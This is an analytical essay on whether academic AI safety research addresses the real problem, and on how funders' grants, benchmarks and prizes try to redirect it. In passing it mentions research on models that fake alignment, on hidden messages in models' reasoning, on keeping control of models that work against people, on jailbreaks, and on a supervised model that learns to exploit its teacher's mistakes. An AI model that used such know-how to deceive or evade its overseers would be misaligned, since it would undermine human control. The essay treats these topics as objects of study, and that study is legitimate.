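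An example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, quoted by Leech, shows how the overlap could arise. A cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so a company that wants to sell cleaning robots first has to find a better way to tell them what people want.

In simplified form, Leech's calculation was

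academic contribution = number of researchers × relevant share of their work × (1 − discount).

He used head counts because they were easy to get. His 80 percent discount allows for relevant academic work being less useful than work aimed directly at the problem. He acknowledged that he had not tried to estimate differences in quality, or how much research merely chases proxies. The worry about academic safety research is that it chases such proxies, so this is a large omission for anyone who wants to use his estimate to counter that worry.

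One commenter replied that the small community did about 70 percent of the work when weighted by value, so the discount should be much larger. The commenter also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions over two decades, but two from the small community in the previous year that seemed more important. Leech answered that he had listed only the nine he happened to notice. He invited others to replace his head counts with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

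Paper counts are a crude substitute, but they show how much depends on the discount. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could check, 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder and 804 did not. There were therefore about 5.4 papers from outsiders for each one from the organised field. If *d* is the discount on outsiders' papers, their share of the total value is 5.4(1 − *d*) / (1 + 5.4(1 − *d*)):

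| Discount on outsiders' papers | Outsiders' share of the value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 92% | 30% |
| 98% | 10% |

With Leech's discount, the two groups contribute about equally. The discount would have to be 92 percent for the organised field to reach the commenter's 70 percent. Another reader of Leech's post was unsure whether working on a relevant topic for the wrong reasons makes research 10 percent or 98 percent less useful, a range that covers nearly the whole table.

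The ratio of 5.4 is also uncertain. It leaves out forum posts, where the organised field publishes much of its work, and the general AI research that Leech wanted to include. The count also places Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, in the organised field, so it does not separate universities from everyone else. If there were 50 papers by outsiders for each paper by an insider, outsiders would still contribute half the total value even with their papers discounted by 98 percent.

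The reader who suggested that range didn't think a large discount was a reason to ignore academia. If academics lose 98 percent of their potential value by pursuing the wrong goals, reducing that loss to 96 percent would double what they contribute.

### Pressures on companies and nonprofits

Researchers outside universities don't need to please conference reviewers, but they have to please somebody:

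| | Who decides whether the work continues | What they tend to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Reviewers, hiring committees and grant agencies | Results that are quick to get and easy to compare |
| Companies | Managers with products to sell and rivals to beat | Work that also improves the product |
| Nonprofits | A few donors | Work that fits the donors' view of the problem |

*What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how the company pressure worked. According to the essay, alignment researchers increasingly justified projects by their expected consequences, and almost any project helps in some imaginable future. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Its supporters presented it as alignment research because a model that can look things up may be more honest. The work led directly to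 ChatGPT, which one researcher described to the essay's author as WebGPT without the web.

The essay also argues that OpenAI's early work on training language models from human preferences looked much like work aimed only at making them more capable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent that training, disputes its importance for ChatGPT and thinks training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The essay relies partly on memory and on judgments about motives, which outsiders can't easily check. Its complaint also differs from the one about universities, because these methods did work on more capable models. The author objects that they helped companies build such models faster. But they got support for a similar reason to method A, in that they visibly improved present systems.

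Companies can also stop research from being published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

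Nonprofits usually have more freedom to publish, but much of their money comes from one funder. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, including some at universities. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many people in these groups live in the same few cities and know one another well, and Transformer warns that they may mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also said the field was too insular, did too little independent thinking and had supported the leading AI companies. Others said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, which is nearly the opposite of relying too much on benchmarks. The interviewer did not aim for a representative sample, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research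 Institute, the best-known center of theoretical work, was available to answer.

Nonprofits and companies have also moved towards work on present systems. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, which covers the whole field, foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that staff at technical safety organisations mostly work on empirical topics such as aligning language models, jailbreaks and robustness. Academic incentives are probably not the main cause of this shift, since people with other incentives made similar choices. A simpler explanation is that everyone now has language models to experiment on. Donors and researchers may also believe, as Christiano did, that advanced AI will resemble these models.

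Researchers also move between the three kinds of institution. *What holds AI safety together?* examined the co-authors of 200 papers. Fewer than 10 percent had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60 percent of the authors who did most to connect the others. Most of the group had changed jobs in mid-career. But Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the companies and universities they studied. These findings could both be true if ideas spread between institutions mainly when people change employers.

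The worry is more serious for universities because an academic without access to a company's next model may never find out that a method fails on it. A company that adopts a poor method can try it on that model and see it fail, if the failure is visible.

### Independence, training and breadth

Professors can criticise a company's product without approval from its lawyers, and this affects what they study. Strauss and colleagues found 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, after dividing credit by authorship. Research on ethics and bias was also much more prominent at universities. This breadth is useful if nobody knows which danger will matter most, but less so to someone who is sure that the danger is a system seeking power, since neither topic deals with that directly.

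Academics can also publish failures, including other people's, as they did with the defences against altered images and with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind published disappointing results on autoencoders too, but it had to be willing to report bad news about its own project. Academics use this freedom less than they could, judging by the lack of independent checks in Navaie's pilot.

Leech considered training one of academia's great advantages, because the small community had too few senior people to guide beginners. The commenter who disputed his estimate replied that most doctoral students in safety had supervisors without much useful to say about long-term alignment. Such a supervisor may still teach a student to design a fair experiment and notice when a result is too good to be true, skills that apply to any method. Choosing the right problem is harder to learn from that supervisor,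 though the student can get advice on it elsewhere. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

Academic freedom may matter most for questions that nobody knows how to organise a project around. Another reader of Leech's post expected progress on deep mathematical or philosophical problems to come by luck, from people free to follow their interests. The reader thought that making an actual system safe would be a large engineering job that only its builders could do. If so, universities would be best suited to agent foundations, but that topic makes up less than 2 percent of the papers in each count.

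### What they would otherwise do

An academic's safety research displaces better work only if she, or someone who depends on the same money or attention, would otherwise have done that work. The growth in safety papers suggests that this rarely happens. The three conferences had nine safety papers in 2019, and the two that had met by the time of the 2026 count had 999. Too few people specialized in safety in 2019 to write that many papers, so most of the later authors must have come from other subjects or started as students.

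Many newcomers to safety research would probably have written ordinary machine-learning papers otherwise, and some would have worked on ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers in their collection had used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. But in Silva's data, ethics kept a roughly steady share of accepted papers, between 5 and 7 percent, while safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. So safety can't have drawn most of its newcomers from ethics, unless other researchers replaced those who left.

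The organised safety field's known output at these conferences rose from 5 papers in 2019 to 150 in 2026, even though its share fell from more than half to 16 percent. The conferences also grew and kept accepting between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, so weak safety papers did not simply replace strong ones. Agent foundations has a tiny share partly because everything else grew. Silva counted 37 agent foundations papers over six years, and only 34 safety papers of any kind in 2020, so there were never many to displace.

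Even a low rate of displacement could set safety research back if it affected people who would otherwise have done much more valuable work. Suppose twenty academics each contribute one unit of useful safety research, and nineteen of them would otherwise have contributed nothing. If the twentieth gave up a project worth ten units to join them, the group still adds ten units overall. If she gave up a project worth fifty, the result is a net loss of thirty units. Paper counts can't distinguish these cases because they don't include the project she gave up.

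Better work must also have been possible. The forum post found 34 conference papers on scheming and 55 on dangerous capabilities, so reviewers accept research on those subjects, although nobody has counted how much they reject. Money and access may be harder to get than a reviewer's approval. A student who can't pay raters had no real option of using method B instead of method A. Without A, she would probably have tried a similar method or left safety for another subject. If a funder paid the raters, she could choose either method.

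## Grants and calls for proposals meant to redirect academics

The student in the earlier example could test method B, in which a second model points out possible mistakes, instead of settling for method A if a funder paid for the raters. Some funders try to make such choices possible. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that the grant-maker they lead, Open Philanthropy, began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did.

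A funder can influence academics mainly by choosing topics, choosing people, requiring applicants to explain how their work would reduce danger, judging results before paying more, and supplying computing power. Each changes a different part of the student's situation. A grant can pay for raters, for example, but conference reviewers may still ask why she didn't use the usual benchmark.

### The 2021 call

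In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for alignment projects on deep learning systems in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Each applicant wrote two to five pages on the project's steps, what people would learn if it went well, and how this would help avoid the failures the call described, such as raters being unable to judge a system's work. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to spend most of the space on the first two parts, but promised to examine the third critically.

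The third part makes method A harder to defend. A student who proposes to raise a score on school mathematics from 94 to 96 percent has to explain how this would help once nobody can check the answers. If she proposes method B, she can answer that raters may be able to check one suspicious line even when they can't read the whole program. A critic can then attack that assumption, for instance by asking what happens when a mistake is spread over many lines.

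But people can learn to write such explanations, just as they learn to chase benchmark scores. Almost any project would help in some imaginable future, a complaint the essay *What just happened?* made about OpenAI. The requirement therefore works only if reviewers can distinguish good explanations from merely fluent ones.

Open Philanthropy kept a role for benchmarks in the research it sought. For work on truthful and honest AI, it asked for systems that never say false things and still do well on standard benchmarks, and it welcomed new benchmarks for honesty. It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models.

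Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $15,700,072 in awards made in April 2022. The original figure was $14,459,002, which Open Philanthropy updated in March 2024. All but one of the 23 recipients now listed were at universities. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, five on interpretability and one on something else. Only two received grants for measuring and forecasting risks. That topic included how risks change as systems improve, so it was the closest to the question of which methods will last. Perhaps few people applied, or the proposals were weak.

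Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months. Open Philanthropy did not plan to renew the grants, but said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for more. David Bau of Northeastern University, for example, later received another $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models.

Rewarding good work is sensible, but it can bring back the selection problem that the grant was supposed to relieve. In the earlier model of a hundred researchers, the yearly success rate was 60 percent on the easy problem and 10 percent on the hard one. Over a two-year grant, 84 percent of those on the easy problem would get at least one result (1 − 0.4²), compared with 19 percent of those on the hard one (1 − 0.9²). A funder that counted results would mostly invite back people working on the easy problem, even if it had first funded equal numbers on both problems.

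### Four students out of 397

Open Philanthropy also tried choosing people and letting them find the topics. In 2021 it committed about $1 million over five years to four doctoral students chosen from 397 applicants, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. (The announcement profiles five people, without explanation.) Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, and met once or twice a year to discuss it.

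A five-year fellowship gives a student time to work on a problem she may not solve. She could spend two years on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has internally, and still have three years left if she fails. But the fellowship doesn't change what hiring committees want, so she may decide to publish on something easier before she graduates.

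The mandate was broad enough to include topics with little connection to safety. One of the 2021 profiles describes research that applies machine learning to fields such as structural biology. Another fellow, Collin Burns, wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy, and in 2023 he was first author of a paper on whether weak supervisors can train stronger models. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, cites that paper when discussing how to oversee superhuman systems. Burns did that work at OpenAI, so selecting fellows can lead to relevant research without changing what universities do.

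From 2019 to 2022, the fellowship supported 33 students for about $7.5 million, less than half the cost of the projects from the 2021 call. This is good value if a funder can recognise good judgment in applicants who have published little.

### Guarantees instead of scores

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds many more academics than the few dozen a private foundation can pay, and its grants probably count for more when a university decides on promotion. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced $20 million over two years for research on systems that contain machine learning. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, which gave it $5 million for the programme, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

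NSF addressed the worry about benchmarks more directly than Open Philanthropy had. It wrote that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance about how it will behave in unprecedented conditions, and it refused to consider projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. That rule excludes the kind of safetywashing that Ren and colleagues tried to measure a year later.

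Applicants had to promise an end-to-end guarantee, which covers the whole system and not only the part that learns. For example, a team might claim that a delivery robot will hit a pedestrian less than once in ten million crossings, provided that its cameras work and nobody runs faster than 25 miles an hour. The team would have to state the claim in plain English, list the assumptions, and explain how to check both. If fog blinds the cameras, it is clear that the guarantee no longer applies, whereas a score of 97 percent on test videos comes with no such conditions. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked a required section. For grants above $800,000, the team had to run experiments on an actual system.

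This is a good way to make researchers say where their methods stop working. It is easier to do for robots than for chatbots, because "do not hit pedestrians" is much easier to define than "do not mislead the user". Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, accept that safety is less well defined for chatbots and depends more on context. The penalties for side effects had a similar weakness, since researchers could calculate them in a gridworld but not for a language model.

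### The relabelling prediction

In a reply to PabloAMC, Steven Byrnes predicted that universities would respond to endowed professorships in AGI safety by relabelling existing work. He thought project grants were different, because a funder can judge each project on its merits and compare it with projects outside academia. The NSF programme funded projects, so it can't confirm or refute his prediction. But applicants for project grants can also relabel existing work, so it is worth checking what research the programme funded.

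NSF divided the first $10.9 million among 11 projects. Judging by NSF's short summaries, eight concern robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems, or the reinforcement learning and control methods behind them. A team at Wisconsin works on detecting data unlike the training data. The remaining two projects concern generative AI. A Harvard team seeks theoretical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour, and its project is the only one of the 11 whose title mentions the long term. A team at UCLA and Illinois develops ways to check and enforce limits on what a model generates.

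Some of this work continues established research. The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina are designing Data-enabled Simplex. Control engineers have used the name Simplex since the 1990s for a design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complicated one misbehaves. The University of Virginia's project stress-tests existing software for autonomous vehicles by generating rare but realistic situations in which it may fail.

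However, this isn't relabelling in Byrnes's sense. Alur and colleagues write that the safety of robots and other autonomous systems prompted NSF to create the programme, so people who had spent years on safe robots could apply without pretending to do anything else. The summaries describe only planned work, so they can't show how much each team changed direction. Comparing each team's papers from before and after the grant would show more.

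For a funder concerned mainly about advanced AI, the result may still resemble what Byrnes feared. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the planned total, and a quarter of the first round is about $2.7 million. If the 11 awards were of similar size, the two projects on generative AI together received about $2 million. A funder who valued only those two would have done better to fund them directly, unless NSF's involvement also made the subject more respectable.

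That calculation is too harsh because it counts the other nine projects as worthless for advanced AI. A monitor that detects an unfamiliar situation and hands control to a trusted backup could be useful for many kinds of system. But the backup has to be good enough to do the job, which is hard to arrange when the system it replaces is more capable than anything else available.

The programme may also have brought roboticists and language researchers together. In February 2025, its grantees met with a wider group of safety researchers for a day at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alur and colleagues wrote a report setting out a new research agenda based on the discussions. Greg Durrett, who co-wrote the report, had received a grant under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Roboticists and language researchers talked to each other at the meeting, but that doesn't show that either group changed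 its research.

### Three later calls

By 2025 funders had more money and more detailed ideas about what to pay for. Open Philanthropy published a call for technical safety research early that year, and the UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July. Schmidt Sciences followed in 2026.

| | Open Philanthropy (2025) | Alignment Project (2025) | Schmidt Sciences (2026) |
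|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or awarded | About $40 million | Over £27 million | No total given |
| Size of grants | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more |
| How it steers topics | 21 areas, some marked as favourites | Two broad questions about misaligned AI | Three aims, with a list of excluded subjects |
| Help besides salaries | Payment for computing and model access | Computing, model access, advice from staff | Computing, model access, software engineers |

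Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals* as favourites. They include experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, work on hidden messages in models' written reasoning, and tests of whether people can keep control of models that work against them. It also asked for useful applications of interpretability, noting that interpretability methods had rarely beaten simpler ones, and for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, the technique that disappointed several groups in 2025.

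Open Philanthropy wrote that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe seem likely to break down at higher levels of capability, and that it was far from confident any existing technique would keep working. Yet it set a high bar for proposals in three areas, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and conceptual work on the dangers of powerful AI. It encouraged applicants with other options to avoid these areas.

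The high bar for theoretical work has a reasonable explanation. Reviewers can usually see when an experiment has failed, but a bad theory of superintelligence may look much like a good one. A funder expecting hundreds of proposals may need to discourage the kind it is worst at judging. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favored areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance. Wentworth might call this a streetlight effect among funders. The high bar does less damage if another funder has evaluators who can judge theoretical work.

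In the same call, Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money to new professors and people applying for faculty jobs, who are at the stage when they have the least money and the most need to publish. The first application was only 300 words long, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics. A professor could propose an idea in an afternoon before deciding whether to change subject.

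The UK programme gave applicants more help. Shortlisted applicants worked with a research sponsor for four weeks, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute helped them explain more clearly how their research would reduce danger. The Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million, which later grew to £27 million. Under the Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60.

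This help can turn an expert in another field into a useful safety researcher. A specialist in learning theory may have a method that suits the problem but not know which version of the problem matters. But if a sponsor supplies the argument for why the work matters, reviewers can't tell from the proposal whether the applicant understands it well enough to change course when the first experiment fails. The UK AI Security Institute also pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on milestones. That is harmless if a milestone is "run the experiment with 40 raters", but a milestone such as "improve on existing methods" would favor easy problems.

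Schmidt Sciences went furthest in telling applicants what not to send. Its list of common reasons why proposals fail includes benchmarks or other evaluations without a credible argument for their validity. Applicants should show that a test measures what they claim, predicts behaviour elsewhere, and stays informative when people try to score well on it. They should also say what they would learn if the project failed. One criterion is whether the work can produce "generalizable insight". In the agenda behind the call, the funder asks for methods that change what systems learn and not only what they say.

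A student proposing method A could satisfy the old standard by promising a higher score. Under these criteria, she would also have to argue that the gain will hold on different tasks and in larger models. If she proposed method B, she would have to explain why tasks that her raters can't check today resemble tasks that nobody will be able to check later. In either case, if she plans to find out how long a program has to be before raters stop noticing mistakes, she will learn something even if her method performs worse.

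These demands address the measurement premise better than a general request for impact does. The main difficulty remains, because an applicant can't show that a test predicts the behaviour of systems that don't exist. Reviewers have to judge an argument instead, and they may prefer arguments like their own. Still, many of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked even much more modest evidence that their benchmarks were valid.

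Open Philanthropy starred research on jailbreaks and related failures, but Schmidt Sciences, the other American philanthropy, excluded the discovery of new jailbreaks unless it contributed to a basic science of robustness. Schmidt Sciences also sent projects solely about interpretability to a separate programme. It preferred collaborations between laboratories, and considered grouping projects on overseeing superhuman systems to speed up experiments. According to its agenda, most work on such oversight had been theoretical, but models had become capable enough for researchers to test when oversight methods fail.

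Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, to 10 percent, which may put universities off. Many American universities charge the federal government several times that rate, so a professor may have to persuade university administrators to accept the grant.

### A year with the largest models

Even well-paid academics usually can't test their methods on the most capable models. AI Forge, a programme of NSF and DARPA (the American military's research agency), is meant to give university researchers access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use (DARPA, 2026).

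DARPA's *AI Forge*, the official description, outlines a forum of universities, companies and government bodies that will choose, fund and manage university-led projects, with a nonprofit administering the forum. The subjects are interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. According to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, control includes groundwork for keeping people in charge of "future, more capable AI systems". In June 2026, DARPA asked universities through its *AI Forge Program* (2026) what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses. NSF planned to launch the forum that summer. DARPA's description lists no awards.

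This kind of access would let the student test methods A and B on a model whose work raters already find hard to check. It would also let academics repeat old comparisons on new models to see whether the methods that won before still win.

The projects' short length is less encouraging. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a consultancy's summary, reports funding of about $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to one year. A year is enough time to test an existing method on a better model, but probably not enough to invent a new method and find out why it fails.

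The companies would also help run the forum. DARPA tells them that taking part will build their credibility in national security and help them shape how people verify the next generation of systems. An academic who depends on a company's model may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about it. EverGlade reports that participants would share the resulting intellectual property, preferably through open-source licences. Sharing it would make methods easier for others to test, but would leave open who can block a paper's publication.

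### Funders' influence on the subject

People who doubt the funders' view of AI see a problem with the wider AI safety community, not just with a few badly designed grants. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping communities that sustain themselves through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. These communities draw heavily on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Their members also work in companies, universities and government, where they influence how others discuss the harms of AI.

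Critics say such field-building narrows the subject, and the way grants work explains why. Suppose a funder believes that power-seeking systems are the main danger. It pays for research on them, the researchers publish, and some of them help judge the next round of proposals. After a few rounds, nearly every expert on the funder's list studies power-seeking systems. An outsider may take their agreement as independent evidence that these systems are the main danger, though the funder's original belief produced much of that agreement.

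Berger and Oehlsen reply that Open Philanthropy deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with each other. It funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier. It also ran an essay contest about AI risks and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views.

In these examples, a funder did pay for unwelcome conclusions. But the two groups disagreed about how dangerous AI is in one respect, biological attacks, and both accepted that the question deserved study. The examples would not reassure a critic who thinks the money should go to research on biased hiring systems instead. Open Philanthropy says it concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, and Schmidt Sciences excludes research on fairness and bias unless it bears on the questions in its agenda.

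Targeted grants are also meant to narrow research to some extent, since a funder who supported every subject in proportion to its current size would redirect nobody. Narrowing becomes harmful when too few other funders support the subjects left out, or when money for one subject draws researchers away from another. The second effect looks small so far, since ethics kept a steady share of conference papers in Silva's data while safety grew.

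Some programmes that look separate get part of their money from the same funders. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its supporters. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. OpenAI said the money would not affect which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also said it wanted to pay for work that would stay useful if today's leading methods stop working on larger systems. OpenAI has invested heavily in those methods, but it takes that possibility seriously enough to pay for alternatives.

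Company money doesn't always go to alternatives. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, has paid for several evaluations of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to the University of Illinois for testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. Such tests help developers decide what they can release, but the results describe the models available at the time.

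### Signs that academics changed course

The best evidence that these programmes redirected anyone is indirect. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work, but gave no figures. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that academics will propose alignment research when someone offers to pay for it, but not how many applicants were new to the subject or would have done the research anyway.

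Safety's share of conference papers has also grown quickly, but present evidence doesn't support attributing most of that growth to grants. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only about a sixth of the 2026 papers it could check. Grants might also have attracted people who didn't receive one by making the subject respectable, but the release of ChatGPT could explain the growth too.

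The Alignment Project allows a better comparison, because 41 shortlisted teams did not get money. Suppose that 60 percent of the funded teams and 35 percent of the others published alignment research within three years. That 25-point gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the funded proposals were presumably better from the start, which would probably explain part of the gap. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing at random among the proposals that its reviewers rank close to the cut-off.

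Such a study should look at what the teams publish as well as how much. A professor who moves from image recognition to raising scores on a refusal benchmark has changed subject but may have kept the same research habits. Counting the papers that test a method on several sizes of model, or that report the conditions under which it fails, would be more informative.

The redirected work should also continue after the money runs out. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026 and promised a second round. The Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student who began work on method B with a two-year grant is still several years away from any chance of tenure. If no funder pays for the raters in the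 third year, method A will again be the safer choice for her.

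## Agendas, prizes and experiments that stand in for future systems

Conferences keep rewarding clear gains on a recognised test after grants run out, so some people in the field try to change the test rather than the rewards. Suppose someone released a benchmark of programs too long for raters to check unaided, and withheld the correct verdicts to use for scoring. The student would probably score higher with method B, in which a second model points out possible mistakes, than with method A, which relies on the raters alone. The reviewers who preferred A when the test was school mathematics would now prefer B by the same standards.

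People who do this accept the rewards premise and try to make the measurement premise false. They fail if making the problem easy to score removes whatever will make advanced AI hard to control.

### Agendas for people outside the field

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) addresses machine-learning researchers who might never have thought about advanced AI. It lists four problems: making models withstand attacks and unusual events, detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour, getting models to pursue what people value, and using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. It discusses tilted stop signs, the Boeing 737 MAX, and the day in 2010 when automated traders wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, but does not make a full case that AI could end humanity. A reviewer can agree that a car should recognise a tilted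 stop sign without an opinion about superintelligence.

They focused on problems likely to get harder as models improve, a rule similar to the correlation test that Ren and colleagues later applied to benchmarks. They also argued that safety methods need to survive years of criticism. By that standard, a method that recently set a benchmark record has barely been tested. Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem, for example, passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the error.

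In a follow-up, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, dealt openly with existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. They offered researchers a worksheet, the X-Risk Sheet, for analysing how a safety paper bears on such risks. They also proposed counting reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

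*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*),

so 90 percent is one nine and 99.9 percent is three. Raising a score from 50 to 60 percent adds ten points but only a tenth of a nine. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than a point but a whole nine, because nine failures in ten disappear. Reviewers who counted in nines would give more credit for work on rare failures. They would also need bigger tests, since a system with three nines fails about once on a benchmark of a thousand questions, too seldom for anyone to measure the rate.

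Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding a direct link between a paper and a particular disaster, because research can also help indirectly, for instance by making safety features cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. That is reasonable, but accepting indirect benefits makes the worksheet easier to fill in for almost any paper.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) suggests work that researchers could do now that developers would find useful for future systems. It calls the list a "tasting menu" and offers no funding or support. Many of the suggestions concern what benchmark scores leave out. For jailbreaks, it recommends testing whether the model's answers would really help someone do harm, since a model that stops refusing may still give useless instructions. It also describes Anthropic's own alignment measurements as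 relatively superficial, adequate for present chatbots but not for systems that people will use in high-stakes situations nobody can foresee.

The student can cite any of these documents instead of persuading reviewers from scratch that her problem matters, but she still has to find money to pay her raters.

### What simplification removes

Hendrycks and Mazeika think high-quality benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and can draw in a large community. Benchmarks for defences against altered images did attract a great many academics. But most of them studied changes too small to see, which real attackers have little reason to prefer, and this supports the main objection. The 2021 agenda advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one simplification, and suggested studying visible attacks and attacks that nobody has specified beforehand. Unspecified attacks are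 hard to put in a benchmark, because once the organisers publish one, every group can prepare for it.

Anthropic's list suggests a way to include the difficulty of supervising a more intelligent model in a problem that researchers can still score. It compares a model supervised by humans to a student who is more intelligent than her teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks even when she knows they are wrong. If *R*\* is the true mark for an answer and *R* is the mark that a fallible teacher gives, the danger is that the model learns *R* − *R*\*, the pattern of the teacher's mistakes.

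Academics could build a small version with school mathematics. One program gives the true mark, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second, deliberately flawed program also gives 1 to any wrong answer with a neat derivation. The researchers train a model on the flawed marks and test it on the true ones. If method A teaches the model to write neat derivations of wrong answers, the model will score low on the true marks, so this benchmark penalises the failure that the original missed.

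But the researchers had to choose the teacher's mistake. A method that works on simple, nonsensical errors may not work on errors that no one has noticed, and human raters probably make many of those. A benchmark with many different flawed teachers, some of them kept secret, would be a better test.

### Prizes for new benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety has paid people to invent such tests. Its SafeBench competition, sponsored by Schmidt Sciences, awarded $250,000 to eight benchmarks out of nearly a hundred submissions, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three won $50,000 each. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

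Universities helped create at least two of the benchmarks that won first prizes. The company Invariant Labs developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich. AgentDojo tests whether agents stay both useful and secure under attack, so an agent can't do well by refusing every task. Stanford researchers built Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. It measures how skilled agents are at cybersecurity tasks, including breaking into systems, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. Developers can use it as a warning, but it is a poor target for a safety method.

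The money probably mattered less than academic credit. $250,000 shared among a hundred submissions is $2,500 each, much less than a serious benchmark costs to build. AgentDojo had also appeared at NeurIPS before the judges announced the winners. A prize like this may help a good benchmark get noticed, which matters when groups choose which benchmarks to compete on. The judges' third criterion, ease of evaluation, has the drawback of favoring problems that are already easy to score.

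### A prize for getting worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Participants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and showed the trend on GPT-3 models (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). The organisers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also had people answer a sample of the questions to check the labels, since labelling correct answers as wrong can create inverse scaling.

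Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second prize ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000), mainly because the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world. Winners also became co-authors of the paper, which gave them the publication credit that academics need.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models from Google. The largest had used about four and a half times as much computing power as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout. The table gives some examples:

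| Task | What the model has to do | Trend as PaLM models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after seeing many examples with the same answer | Better |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge whether a bet was wise, not whether it paid off | Worse, then better |
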